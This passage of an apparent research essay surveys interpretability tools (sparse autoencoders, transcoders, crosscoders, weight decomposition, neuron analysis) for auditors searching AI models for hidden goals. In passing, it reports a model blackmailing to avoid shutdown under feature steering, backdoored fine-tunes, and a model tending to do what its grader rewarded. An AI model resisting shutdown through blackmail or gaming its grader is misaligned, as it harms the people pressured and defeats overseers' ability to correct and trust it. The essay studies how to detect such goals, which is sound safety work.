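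A signal can also be too spread out for an autoencoder to capture. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) analyses a simplified case in which reasoning produces one steady signal and random variation in many other directions. With the sparsity penalty λ set to 1, an autoencoder that has a latent for each direction does not register anything below 0.5. It captures a steady signal of 3, but misses most of the variation if a total strength of 3 is spread over 100 directions, because the strength in each is typically only 0.3. If a goal worked through many small adjustments, an autoencoder might similarly show the accompanying tone and little else.

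### Do networks use the features that autoencoders find?

Autoencoders can find apparently meaningful latents even in networks that have learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on language models with random weights. In many cases, a language model could describe the resulting latents about as accurately as latents from trained models. Most of the structure in these latents probably comes from the text itself. But latents in random networks tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens, while those in trained networks became less tied to particular tokens in later layers.

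Anthropic's 2024 update reports some evidence that models use these features. In a four-layer model, setting latents to zero or doubling them generally did more damage than other changes of the same size. The model therefore seems to depend on these directions, though they may not be the exact variables it uses.

A latent's label can also mislead readers about what the latent does. The May edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features, from a type of transcoder, that are both active on text about the colour green. When the researchers asked a model the colour of grass, suppressing the first feature changed the answer to "Red", but suppressing the second did not change it. The second feature feeds into features for writing colours as numerical codes, and suppressing it changed the model's answer to a question about green's code.

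The same researchers tested several features related to desperation in a fictional scenario in which Claude Haiku 4.5 could avoid being shut down by blackmailing someone. Strengthening one of them led the model to blackmail, but strengthening the others did not. The features had similar labels, but the one that led to blackmail was connected to features for acting on desperation, and the others to features for discussing it. An auditor looking for a goal would also need to distinguish features for acting on the goal from features for discussing it.

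Commenters on Chughtai and Bushnaq's post thought interventions like these could solve much of the problem, because they show which features affect a network's output. Chughtai and Bushnaq agreed that steering gives some information, but doubted that it could distinguish a true feature of the model from a direction that is only close to one.

Another commenter defended latents such as "red square", arguing that someone could still work out what the network does with red things by adding up the effects of "red square" and "red circle". The commenter added that knowing the network represents red squares is much better than knowing nothing. The authors replied that a similar defence would work for the network's individual units, which contain all the information in the activations with no reconstruction error. In their view, the whole job of a decomposition is to work out the features from how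 later layers use them.

They also clarified that autoencoders don't always learn combinations of features instead of individual ones. If three features are active at once in each of two groups, representing every pair with one feature from each group takes nine active latents, while representing the features separately takes six. But the network may not use the sparser description. They accepted that their argument isn't decisive.

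One commenter suggested partly fixing the x² example by recording gradients, the rates at which later quantities change when each activation changes. For the three-unit layer, the gradient of the output is (1, 2, 2) at every input, which is the direction the next layer uses. Anthropic had already proposed adding gradients to the autoencoder's training rule. In a brief test on a one-layer model, the resulting features seemed about as good as ordinary ones.

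### The thermostat's dictionary

For the thermostat with a built-in target, an autoencoder with latents for "too cold" and "too hot" and λ set to 1 could reconstruct the hidden activations (3, 0) as (2.5, 0), and (0, 4) as (0, 3.5). The decoder bias wouldn't supply the missing target of 20 degrees, because the bias depends on how far the recorded room temperatures were from the target.

If the thermostat has a dial and researchers include its setting in the recordings, the result depends on whether the setting varies. If the dial is always at 20, the decoder bias learns 20 and no latent is needed. If the dial is at 25 in 5% of the recordings, the autoencoder can keep 20 in the bias and learn a latent for the extra 5 degrees, which would make the unusual setting easier for a researcher to discover than the usual one.

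### What finding nothing would mean

These limits affect how much an unsuccessful search should reassure an auditor. Suppose the auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has no hidden goal, a 25% chance that it has an explicit one and a 25% chance that it has an implicit one. The search finds an explicit goal 60% of the time when there is one, never finds an implicit one and never gives a false alarm.

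The probability that the search finds nothing is

0.50 + 0.25 × 0.40 + 0.25 = 0.85.

The last two terms, which add up to 0.35, are the cases in which the model has a hidden goal. An auditor who finds nothing should therefore lower the chance of a hidden goal from 50% to 0.35/0.85, or about 41%. Even if the search could detect every explicit goal, finding nothing would lower the chance only to 0.25/0.75, or about 33%.

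The result depends heavily on the auditor's initial view of how networks hold goals. If the auditor initially gave explicit goals a probability of 45% and implicit ones 5%, finding nothing with the original search would lower the probability of a hidden goal to about 32%. Finding nothing with a perfect search for explicit goals would lower it to about 9%. Someone persuaded by Wentworth's argument for retargetable search should therefore find an empty result more reassuring than someone persuaded by Millidge's argument for amortised goals.

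A second autoencoder might find a feature that the first one missed. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports a case in which autoencoders that differed only in their random seed shared 30% of their features. If the two searches failed independently, both would miss an explicit goal 16% of the time, and the chance of a hidden goal would fall to about 37%. But a constant goal that the decoder bias absorbs is likely to be missing from both dictionaries, so the chance would probably fall by less than that.

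The search's success rate is also hard to estimate. Autoencoders can perform poorly even on properties that vary between prompts. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a negative result when they used them to detect harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts. Researchers can measure success at finding hidden goals only on model organisms, whose goals they already know. If those models learned their goals from documents that also appear in the autoencoder's training text, the measured rate will probably overstate success on a model whose goal nobody wrote down. A latent's label may also become wrong if the latent acquires a new role during training, as feature 30277 seems to have done in the open-source copy of Anthropic's auditing experiment.

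## What transcoders and crosscoders add

A sparse autoencoder learns from the activations at one place in a network. For the thermostat, it gets the values of the hidden units without the room temperature that produced them or the action that follows. Transcoders and crosscoders use more information. A transcoder learns to predict a layer's output from its input, so it has to capture how a constant goal affects that output. A crosscoder learns one dictionary for several layers or models, which lets researchers compare a model that has a goal with one that doesn't.

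### Imitating a layer

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, developed the transcoder from an idea that others had proposed but not explored. They applied it to language models. Each layer of a transformer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP, which processes each token's activations separately. If x is the MLP's input, the transcoder computes

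z = max(0, W_enc x + b_enc) and TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec,

and training minimises

‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ Σ z_i.

A transcoder is trained almost like a sparse autoencoder, except that it has to match the MLP's output instead of its own input. Each latent has encoder weights, which determine what activates it, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the output.

As the previous section showed, a sparse autoencoder can't distinguish Colognese's star-seeking planner from the version that avoids stars. A transcoder could, if it were trained to predict a plan's score instead of reconstructing its input. The two planners give the same plan opposite scores, so the transcoder's decoder weights would have opposite signs for them.

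Transcoders also make it possible to read connections between layers. Each MLP adds its output to a running total that later layers read, so an earlier latent i contributes

z_i(x) · (d_i · e_j)

to the input of a later latent j, where d_i is the first latent's decoder direction and e_j is the second's encoder weights. Only z_i depends on the text. If d_i is (2, 1) and e_j is (3, −1), the connection is 6 − 1 = 5 for every input. Sparse autoencoders don't allow this calculation across an MLP, because one latent affects another through the MLP's own units, which respond differently to different inputs.

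### A rule in the connections

A fixed preference could therefore appear as a pattern of connections from situations or outcomes to actions, even if no latent represents it. The nearest example so far is a rule about dates. When GPT-2 small continues "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", it gives higher probability to years after 37. The rule that wars end after they start is the same for every prompt, so no activation has to represent it.

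Dunefsky and colleagues trained a transcoder on an MLP known to matter for this task. Its most important latents respond to start years in a certain range and raise the probability of later years. Someone who compared what activates each latent with what it promotes could work out the rule, although none of the latents represents it. With fewer than 24 latents, the transcoder also did better at the task than the same number of the MLP's own units, or neurons. (The 24th latent made performance drop sharply, apparently because it promoted all years about equally.)

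The researchers also tried to interpret latents without reading any text that activated them. They traced one latent's connections back to other latents for semicolons, surnames, years and an opening bracket, and correctly guessed that it was active on semicolons in academic citations. An auditor could use this method when the texts that most activate a latent seem to have nothing in common.

### The thermostat's transcoder

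For the thermostat with a built-in target of 20 degrees, let the transcoder predict h₁ − h₂ from the room temperature T. This quantity is positive when the room needs heating and negative when it needs cooling. One exact solution is

z₁ = max(0, 20 − T), z₂ = max(0, T − 20), and output = z₁ − z₂.

The encoder biases are +20 and −20, so we can read the target as the threshold where one latent switches off and the other switches on.

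Training might not put the target there, however. Because h₁ − h₂ equals 20 − T at every temperature, the transcoder could also compute

3 + max(0, 17 − T) − max(0, T − 17).

This is just as accurate, and if the median recorded temperature is 17, its latents are less active on average, so its sparsity penalty is lower. Someone who read only the encoder biases would conclude that the target was 17, because the other 3 degrees are in the decoder bias. The whole formula still gives an output of zero at 20.

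Either way, the transcoder's weights contain the target, because no function could predict the action from the temperature without it. But the target doesn't have to be in the latents, and someone reading a list of latents with their most activating texts would still see "too cold" and "too hot".

### Comparisons with sparse autoencoders

Dunefsky and colleagues examined 50 random transcoder latents and 50 random sparse autoencoder latents from the same layer, without knowing which were which. They could interpret 41 of the transcoder's latents and 38 of the autoencoder's. That difference is small, but 16 of the autoencoder's interpretable latents seemed to respond only to a single token, compared with 6 of the transcoder's.

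In *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) found a larger gap. They had a language model write an explanation of each latent, then measured how accurately it could predict which texts activated that latent. They also introduced the skip transcoder, which adds a linear term W_skip x to the output so that the latents only need to account for the rest. The last two rows of the table show how much worse the original model predicted text when one of these tools replaced an MLP's output.

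| Measure | Sparse autoencoder | Transcoder | Skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of explanations, Pythia 160M | 70.2% | 78.7% | 80.9% |
| Accuracy of explanations, Gemma 2 2B | 75.8% | not tested | 79.6% |
| Increase in prediction loss, Pythia 160M | 1.10% | 1.23% | 0.73% |
| Increase in prediction loss, Gemma 2 2B | 1.60% | not tested | 0.53% |

The plain transcoder had clearer latents than the autoencoder but imitated the model slightly less well. The skip transcoder did better on both measures. But its linear term could be a drawback for finding a constant goal. On the thermostat, that term could compute −T and the decoder bias could add 20, so the prediction would be perfect with no active latents.

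Clear explanations also don't prove that the latents match anything in the network. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) tested this on a five-layer language model whose true components they knew. They trained it on children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP to be active at once. They measured how closely each dictionary's directions matched what the neurons in one layer add to the output. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the transcoder averaged 0.709 and the sparse autoencoder 0.465. The transcoder stayed ahead when the researchers changed how many latents could be active or how training selected them, though its resemblance to the MLP it imitates could give it an unfair advantage. A model this small has few abstract concepts, so the result may not extend to goals.

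Paulo and colleagues found about as much absorption in transcoders as in sparse autoencoders, although their measurements were noisy. If a goal is active in every chat, more specific latents could therefore still fire in place of the goal's own latent.

A learned dictionary may not always be necessary. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that about 200 neurons accounted almost completely for how Llama 3.1 8B matches verbs to their subjects. With a better method for choosing components, circuits built from neurons were as small as those built from a sparse autoencoder's latents. Using neurons also avoids the errors that any learned approximation introduces. In the thermostat, for example, the hidden units already have biases of +20 and −20, which a transcoder can only recover or obscure. But subject-verb agreement is a narrow task,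 and it isn't clear that a goal affecting every task would involve so few neurons.

### Attention, errors and indirect paths

In *Circuit Tracing*, Anthropic researchers extended transcoders to whole models. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a cross-layer transcoder, in which each latent reads the activations at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

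ŷ^ℓ = Σ_{k ≤ ℓ} W_dec^{k→ℓ} a^k,

where a^k holds the latents that read from layer k, and ŷ^ℓ is the predicted MLP output at layer ℓ. This makes circuits shorter. On one prompt, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 when each layer had its own transcoder. Separate transcoders remain in use, and *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) relies on them to trace circuits in Qwen-3 models.

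Both kinds imitate only MLPs, so they don't explain why a model attends to one token and not another. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", the method shows that the earlier "Sally" led the model to predict "Sally" again, but not that the model attended to that word because it followed "Aunt". The method could therefore miss a goal that works by directing attention. The risk-taking vector that Wang, Engels and colleagues trained may work this way.

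The imitation is also incomplete. Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLPs in an 18-layer model with their largest cross-layer transcoder, and the most likely next token stayed the same on only half of the test prompts. They also adjusted the replacement to match the original model on each prompt, then compared the effects of changing activations in both. The effects were fairly similar one layer later but differed more over further layers.

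Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* shows how this can affect the interpretation of a fixed rule. Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder on GPT-2 small and used it to re-examine the task about the dates of wars. Many latents were easy to interpret, but one of the most influential promoted large numbers almost regardless of the start year. It could favour 62 as the end of a war that began in 90. Neurons in an earlier study of the same model followed the rule much more closely, so the transcoder seems to divide up the calculation differently.

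A cross-layer transcoder may also skip steps that the model takes. Its sparsity penalty depends on the combined length of the vectors each latent writes across layers. A latent that writes vectors of length 3 to one layer and 4 to the next has a combined length of √(3² + 4²) = 5, whereas two separate latents writing the same vectors would have a total of 7. Training can therefore favour one early latent that writes both results, even if the model computes the second from the first. If a robot's network computes the depot's location and then uses it to choose a turn, the transcoder might connect the robot's surroundings directly to the turn, which would make a network with an explicit goal look as if it ran on habits.

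Connections that hold for all inputs are hard to interpret for another reason. With millions of latents, many pairs have a strong connection by accident but are never active together, so the connection has no effect. Ameisen and colleagues call this interference, and reduce it by multiplying each connection by the first latent's average activation when the second is active, giving more weight to cases where the second is strongly active. This made many connections easier to understand, but it could hide a goal that works by ruling out certain actions. If one latent always prevents another from becoming active, the two are never active together and their connection gets a weight of zero.

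The same correction doesn't shorten the list for a latent that is always active, because that latent is active whenever any other latent is. These calculations also include only direct connections. A latent can affect another through attention or a chain of other latents, and those effects are harder to summarise for every input at once.

### One dictionary for several layers or models

Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced crosscoders in 2024. For activations h^m from several sources m, a crosscoder learns

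ĥ^m = Σ_j f_j d_j^m + b^m.

All sources share the coefficient f_j, which measures how active latent j is, but each source m has its own direction d_j^m for that latent and its own decoder bias b^m.

When a crosscoder is trained on several layers of one model, it can represent a feature that persists through ten layers with one latent instead of ten. This helps researchers follow a goal that changes between inputs. A goal that is the same on every input can still be absorbed into the biases, although comparing the biases of successive layers might show at which layer it appears.

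If the sources are two models running on the same text, a goal that is constant within one model can become a difference between them. Consider two thermostats with targets of 20 and 23 degrees. In a room at 21, their hidden units are (0, 1) and (2, 0), so the first turns on the air conditioning and the second the radiator. The value of h₁ − h₂ is −1 in the first and 2 in the second. The difference is 3, and it is 3 at every temperature because

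(23 − T) − (20 − T) = 3.

This gives the difference between the targets, but not the targets themselves. Thermostats set to 10 and 13 would differ by the same amount. So would two thermostats set to 20 if the second read every room as 3 degrees colder than it was.

The crosscoder may put this difference in a decoder bias instead of a latent. In rooms at 17 and 14 degrees, the first thermostat's hidden activations are (3, 0) and (6, 0), and the second's are (6, 0) and (9, 0). One latent with the direction (1, 0) in both models can account for the variation between rooms, with coefficients of 3 and 6. The second model's decoder bias then adds (3, 0). A researcher who looked only at the latents would see no difference between the models.

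Comparing the models' biases is still more informative than reading only one. Suppose a model's bias is (3, 4), the sum of a goal and a formatting signal, and an earlier version with the same formatting signal but without the goal has a bias of (0, 4). Subtracting the earlier bias from the later one leaves (3, 0), the goal's contribution.

### Latents that only look new

Researchers often use crosscoders to find concepts that a model learned during fine-tuning. They look for latents whose direction has a length near zero in the original model and well above zero in the fine-tuned one. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, using crosscoders trained on web text and chats, and showed that many of these latents are not really new.

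The usual sparsity penalty for latent j, f_j(‖d_j^base‖ + ‖d_j^chat‖), can mislead researchers in two ways. One is complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept contributes 3 units to the chat model's activations and 0.4 to the base model's. With a penalty weight of 1, including the concept in the base reconstruction adds a penalty of 0.4, while leaving it out adds a squared error of only 0.16. Training therefore sets the base direction to zero, although the concept is present in both models.

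The other is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder divides a shared concept between separate latents. A shared latent with activation f and a direction of length 2 in each model adds 4f to the penalty. Two latents, one for each model, add 2f + 2f, so the penalty doesn't favor the shared one. The researchers found such pairs with identical directions.

To detect both problems, Minder and colleagues take a latent that looks new and calculate what amount of it best fits each model's activations. If the amount for the base model is close to zero, the latent is probably specific to the chat model. If the two amounts are similar, the base model already had the concept. The test showed that most of the 3,176 latents that looked new were not specific to the chat model.

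They also trained a crosscoder with a different rule, BatchTopK, which keeps only the most active latents across a batch of texts. Under this rule, splitting a concept between two latents uses two places rather than one, and nothing directly penalises keeping a small base direction. Most of this crosscoder's apparently new latents passed the test, including latents for several kinds of refusal, for false statements by the user and for questions about the model's own feelings.

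To measure how much of the difference in behaviour the crosscoders had captured, the researchers then added the latents' contributions to the base model's activations and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. Including every latent closed 59% of the gap in predictions across whole responses, and 78% near the start. But over whole responses, the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than the part it did reconstruct, and a change of goal could be in either part.

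Even a real difference between the models can be hard to interpret. About 40% of the new latents were active mainly on the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's. A goal present in every chat might produce such latents, but so would the chat format. The theory of reused personas predicts that fine-tuning makes old concepts active in new situations, and crosscoders also can't distinguish this from learning a new concept.

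### Average differences

A simpler method is to run two models on the same texts, subtract one's activations from the other's and average the differences. Constant components that both models share cancel out, leaving those that only one model has. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that narrow fine-tuning, which trains a model on one subject or behaviour, leaves readable traces in these differences.

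This makes average differences a promising way to find a constant goal, but they can miss a complete change of goal. If someone retrained Colognese's planner to seek the gem instead of the star, its hidden units would measure the distance to the gem. With both objects placed at random, the two distances have the same average, so the average difference between the two models' activations would be zero. A crosscoder could learn a separate latent for each distance, because one model's activations would vary with the distance to the star and the other's with the distance to the gem.

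### Goals from broad training

Narrow fine-tuning is a favourable case because the two models differ in little besides what researchers want to find. Broad training changes a model's tone, skills, knowledge and habits, so a new goal would be only one part of the difference. The work on Gemma is closer to this situation. It produced thousands of candidate latents. The examples that Minder and colleagues describe mostly detect kinds of request or statement, and they don't identify an overall objective.

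There may also be no earlier model without the goal. The early version of o3 that Højmark and colleagues studied already had some tendency to do what its grader rewarded. Comparing it with the late version might show what strengthened the tendency but not where it began. If a goal develops gradually over a hundred saved versions, each may differ from the last by too little to notice. Going back to the start of training doesn't necessarily help, either. The maze solver began with random weights, so comparing it with its earliest version would reveal everything it had learned, including how to recognise walls.

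Another option is to compare separately trained models. Subtracting one model's activations from the other's won't work if the models represent the same things along different directions. A crosscoder can handle this because it learns separate directions for each model. But researchers would still need a second model that was similar in most ways and lacked the goal. They can arrange this if they planted the goal themselves, but if nobody intended the goal, they would first have to know which part of the training to change.

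### Faults that remain

Chughtai and Bushnaq think that transcoders and crosscoders improve on sparse autoencoders by using more of a network's structure, but that the basic versions keep some of the same faults.

A commenter on their post gave an example. Suppose an MLP only rotates its input, turning each point (x, y) into (−y, x), and the points in the data lie on a complicated curve. The MLP doesn't use the curve, but a transcoder could still learn a latent for each short stretch of it, and so could a crosscoder trained on the activations before and after the rotation. The latents would predict the output well but describe the data more than the network. Similarly, if "red square" is a shorter description than "red" and "square" at one layer, it may be shorter across several.

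Chughtai and Bushnaq agreed with the commenter. They expected a basic transcoder to struggle with a layer that computes x², because the transcoder would have to combine many latents, though they thought it could probably manage. Their post also proposed dividing up the network's weights directly, without first breaking its activations into features.

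## Reading goals from the weights

Bushnaq and other researchers at Apollo Research developed parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights into components that each do a small part of the network's work. This approach is attractive for finding goals that never change, because a sparse autoencoder can leave a constant goal out of its latents. Whatever makes the network pursue that goal has to be in its weights, so components that add up to the weights must contain it too.

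### Splitting the weights into components

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition. The method treats all of a network's weights as one long list of numbers, θ, and learns components P₁, P₂ and so on, each a list of the same length. Training combines three losses.

The faithfulness loss is the average squared difference between θ and the sum of the components. It pushes the components to add up to the original weights.

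The minimality loss encourages the network to need only a few components for any one input x. The method estimates how much each component affects the output, then adds up the k most influential ones to form a reduced set of weights, κ(x). It penalises the difference D between the original output and the output with the reduced weights:

D(f(x; θ), f(x; κ(x))).

A single component containing the whole network would satisfy both losses, so the simplicity loss penalizes complicated components. For each active component, it adds up λ^p, with p between 0 and 1, over the component's singular values λ, which measure how strongly the component acts along each of its independent directions. If p is 0.5, a component that acts along one direction with strength 4 adds √4 = 2 to the loss, while one that acts along four directions with strength 1 in each adds 4.

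Braun and colleagues tested the method on toy networks whose correct components they knew. One compressed five inputs into two hidden units, and a larger version compressed 40 inputs into ten. Each input had its own column of weights, and the method recovered the directions of these columns with average cosine similarities of 0.998 and 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match. The recovered columns were about 7% to 11% too short. Singular value decomposition, the standard way to split up a matrix, could have found at most two components in the five-input network.

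Another network computed 100 simple functions with only 50 hidden units, so the functions had to share units. The method still found a component for each function. When the researchers spread the 50 units over two layers, the method found components that spanned both, although more of them mixed two functions. The two-layer result is relevant to goals because a goal in the weights may also be spread over several layers.

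Components as long as the whole network take up a lot of memory. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) has the same three aims but is cheaper. As Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, explain, it splits each weight matrix W into pieces,

W ≈ Σ u_c v_cᵀ,

where piece c reads the direction v_c in the layer's input and writes the direction u_c in its output. A separate network predicts how important each piece is for the current input, as a number g_c between 0 and 1. One loss keeps the pieces' sum close to W, and another keeps the importances low by penalising Σ g_c^p. The method then multiplies each piece by a random number m_c between g_c and 1, and a third loss penalises any change in the network's output. A piece with an importance of 1 therefore stays at full strength, while the network has to work with an unimportant piece at any strength.

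The random strengths reveal pieces that only seem unimportant. If one piece adds 5 to the output and another subtracts 5, removing both leaves the output unchanged, but removing only one changes it by 5. The method should therefore mark both as important.

### The thermostat's components

In the thermostat with a built-in target of 20 degrees, the hidden units have weight and bias pairs of (−1, 20) for h₁ and (1, −20) for h₂. Suppose the decomposition has to reproduce h₁ − h₂. Only the first pair matters in a cold room and only the second in a hot one, so a good decomposition would have a heating component and a cooling component. Both would contain the target, because each crosses zero at 20 degrees, even if someone rescales the first pair to (−5, 100). Each component keeps a weight together with its bias, whereas a classifier reading raw weights would have to learn to relate the two.

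The original method would not do this, because Braun and colleagues put all the biases in one component that was active on every input instead of decomposing them. In a large network, a target stored in the biases would be mixed with every other constant in that component, much as it would be in an autoencoder's decoder bias. Biases can be treated as an extra column of each weight matrix, but Braun and colleagues left that for later work.

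Colognese's star-seeking planner is an easier case because its goal is in ordinary weights. Its components would read the star's coordinates and ignore the gem's. The sign of their outgoing weights would also show whether the planner seeks the star or avoids it. An autoencoder trained on the hidden activations can't distinguish the two.

The delivery robot that stores a turn for every junction would be harder to interpret. A decomposition might produce one component per junction, since the robot needs only one stored turn at a time. An auditor would then have an accurate list of turns but would still have to work out where they lead.

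### Components that are always active

A goal that affects every input is also a problem for parameter decomposition. The method's losses separate two mechanisms only if the network sometimes uses one without the other.

Suppose two mechanisms act along perpendicular directions, and each adds 1 to the simplicity loss whenever its component is active. If each matters for a different half of 100 inputs, separate components add 50 + 50 = 100 to the loss. A merged component would be active on all 100 inputs and add 200. If both mechanisms matter for every input, the loss is 200 either way, but the merged component takes up one of the k places instead of two. The original method would therefore tend to merge a goal that is active in every chat with whatever else every chat requires.

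Rank-one pieces can't merge so freely, because each reads one direction and writes one direction. But researchers may then group pieces that the network uses at the same time, which would mix the goal's pieces with the others again. The group would still contain the goal's weights, whereas an autoencoder's decoder bias keeps only the sum of the constant activations that such weights produce.

### How far the method has scaled

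Researchers had applied the stochastic version to one layer of GPT-2 small but not to a whole language model. Bushnaq and colleagues made the test of unimportant pieces stricter. They still chose strengths at random, but they also searched for the combination that would damage the output most. They added a loss that discourages pieces from being active too often.

They used this method on a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, decomposing all of it except the matrices that turn words into vectors and back. About 10,000 pieces remained in use, and the model needed an average of 205 of them at each token. What they learned also let them rewrite by hand the part of the model that predicts emoticons.

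The decomposition is far from complete. With only the pieces marked as important, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 12% of its training. Removing pieces marked as unimportant could also change the output. A search for damaging combinations produced a difference from the original output of 0.83 on a standard measure after 20 steps and 25.3 after 160, compared with about 67 when all the weight matrices are set to zero. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a decomposition should withstand every such attack, but it is still risky to dismiss an "unimportant" piece that might belong to a hidden goal.

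The October version of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) has better evidence that the pieces reflect the network and not just its data. When the researchers allowed between half and four times as many pieces, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, though they counted pieces slightly differently for this test. By contrast, transcoders given larger dictionaries used almost all the extra latents, often by splitting broad ones into narrower ones.

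The pieces also cover attention, which transcoders leave unexplained. One piece that helps compute attention queries is active on forms of "to be", and another that helps compute the keys they are matched against is active on words such as "there" and "it". Such pieces could help reveal a goal that works by directing attention, as the trained preference for risk may do.

In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) decomposed weights in models of up to 8 billion parameters. To compare methods, they used one weight matrix from each of three models and tested whether a language model could pick out one text that didn't belong among texts that activated the same component. On the Gemma 2 2B matrix, their method scored 62% and Bushnaq and colleagues' method scored 20%, which is no better than guessing.

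Cao and colleagues improved the result by learning a sparse dictionary of activations alongside the weight components and using each latent to switch one component on or off. This makes the components easier to name, but the method may have the same difficulty with constants as the dictionary. If a goal has no latent of its own, no component is specifically tied to it.

Decomposing only the parts of the weights that matter for certain inputs takes less compute than decomposing all of them. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey do this by using one large catch-all component for everything else. From a small language model, they extracted a submodel that handles only CSS, the code that styles web pages. An auditor could use this method to follow up a suspicion, but would first have to know which inputs to choose.

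Bushnaq and colleagues' method may scale beyond eight billion parameters. In *SVD and VPD*, the pseudonymous blogger bigsnarfdude (2026) describes running it on a model with 13 billion, though a blog post is weaker evidence than the papers.

### Comparing weights before and after training

Researchers who have two versions of a model can avoid decomposing everything by subtracting one set of weights from the other. For each matrix, the difference is

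ΔW = W_after − W_before,

and for an input x, training has added ΔW x to the layer's output. Singular value decomposition sorts ΔW into pieces from strongest to weakest. Suppose the strongest piece reads the direction (1, 0) and writes (0, 3). An input of (2, 5) then gets an extra (0, 6). If every chat has about the same amount of the first direction, training has in effect added a constant vector to every chat.

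Comparing weights can reveal a change of goal that doesn't show up in average activations. Retraining the star-seeking planner to seek the gem may not change its average hidden activations, but in the simplest case it changes eight weights. For each of the four hidden units, the weight on one of the star's coordinates becomes zero, and the weight on the matching coordinate of the gem goes from zero to the star weight's old value.

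Language models are much harder to compare this way, but in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. Their fine-tuned models had backdoors (behaviours that appear only after a trigger), emergent misalignment, or traits learned from another model's apparently unrelated output. The comparisons helped them find the neurons behind the trained behaviour and build auditing methods that detect such behaviour from the weights. They also concluded that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons already had, which supports the view that new goals often draw on old concepts.

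Comparing two versions of a model can also show when it acquired a behaviour. If a tendency appears in the weight changes from one stage of training but not in those from the stage before, an auditor knows which training data to examine.

However, the weights that changed may not be the ones that stored an older goal. The transplants in the Craftax agent, for example, installed new goals without showing where the old one was. Broad training also changes weights for many reasons at once. Cao and colleagues suggest decomposing the weights and activations of both versions together to find which mechanisms changed, but they leave this for future work.

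### Networks that are easier to read

Another approach is to train networks in which most weights are zero. Each unit then depends on only a few others, so a person can follow its connections. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) found that 12% to 31% of the weights in such a network each have a single short description of their purpose.

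Being able to read 31% of individual weights is a lot, but a goal would probably involve a chain of them. If a chain contains three weights and the readable ones are scattered at random, the chance that all three are readable is about 3%. Developers also have to train a network this way from the start, so the approach doesn't directly help with inspecting an ordinary model.

Ordinary models may be easier to read than most researchers thought. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata argued that the usual reason for training dictionaries is mostly wrong. That reason is that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, apparently because networks have more concepts than neurons. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, and estimates that in Qwen3-32B about 90% of these have one main function, 7% have two related functions,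 and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, researchers on a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons.

Cammarata thinks many apparent mixtures are related meanings that accumulated during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls the argument a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on the chosen thresholds.

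Shone and Dunlap (2026) found similar evidence through Anthropic's research programme for fellows. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, they looked at what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what activates them. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. For example, one neuron in a Llama model is active in a question about a password-cracking tool and in one about the fourth Gospel, but in both cases it promotes the word "John", which is part of the tool's name and the name of the Gospel's author.

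*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion to Cammarata's essay, tested a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters. When the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in its expert layers to zero, its prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. Given a short description of a neuron, a language model could also tell a passage that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The researchers acknowledge that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

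In reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token when each model's loss is allowed to rise by 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose about twentyfold. An auditor would therefore have many more neurons to read in a larger model, though this doesn't show that the neurons are hard to understand.

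If Cammarata is right, auditors could study a model's own neurons without training a dictionary first, so no constant would be lost in a decoder bias. Fixed weights also determine what each neuron reads and writes, so researchers could trace connections in the model itself instead of in an imitation. Arora and colleagues have built compact circuits for narrow tasks this way.

But understandable neurons would not be enough to reveal a goal. Although the thermostat's hidden units are easy to label, an auditor still has to read their biases to find its target of 20.

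### What the inputs stand for

The main objection to reading goals from weights is that we can't interpret the weights until we know what their inputs stand for. If the sensor reads degrees Celsius, the pair (−1, 20) sets a target of 20 °C, a comfortable room temperature. If it reads Fahrenheit, the same pair sets a target of about −7 °C. If it measures humidity, the network isn't controlling temperature.

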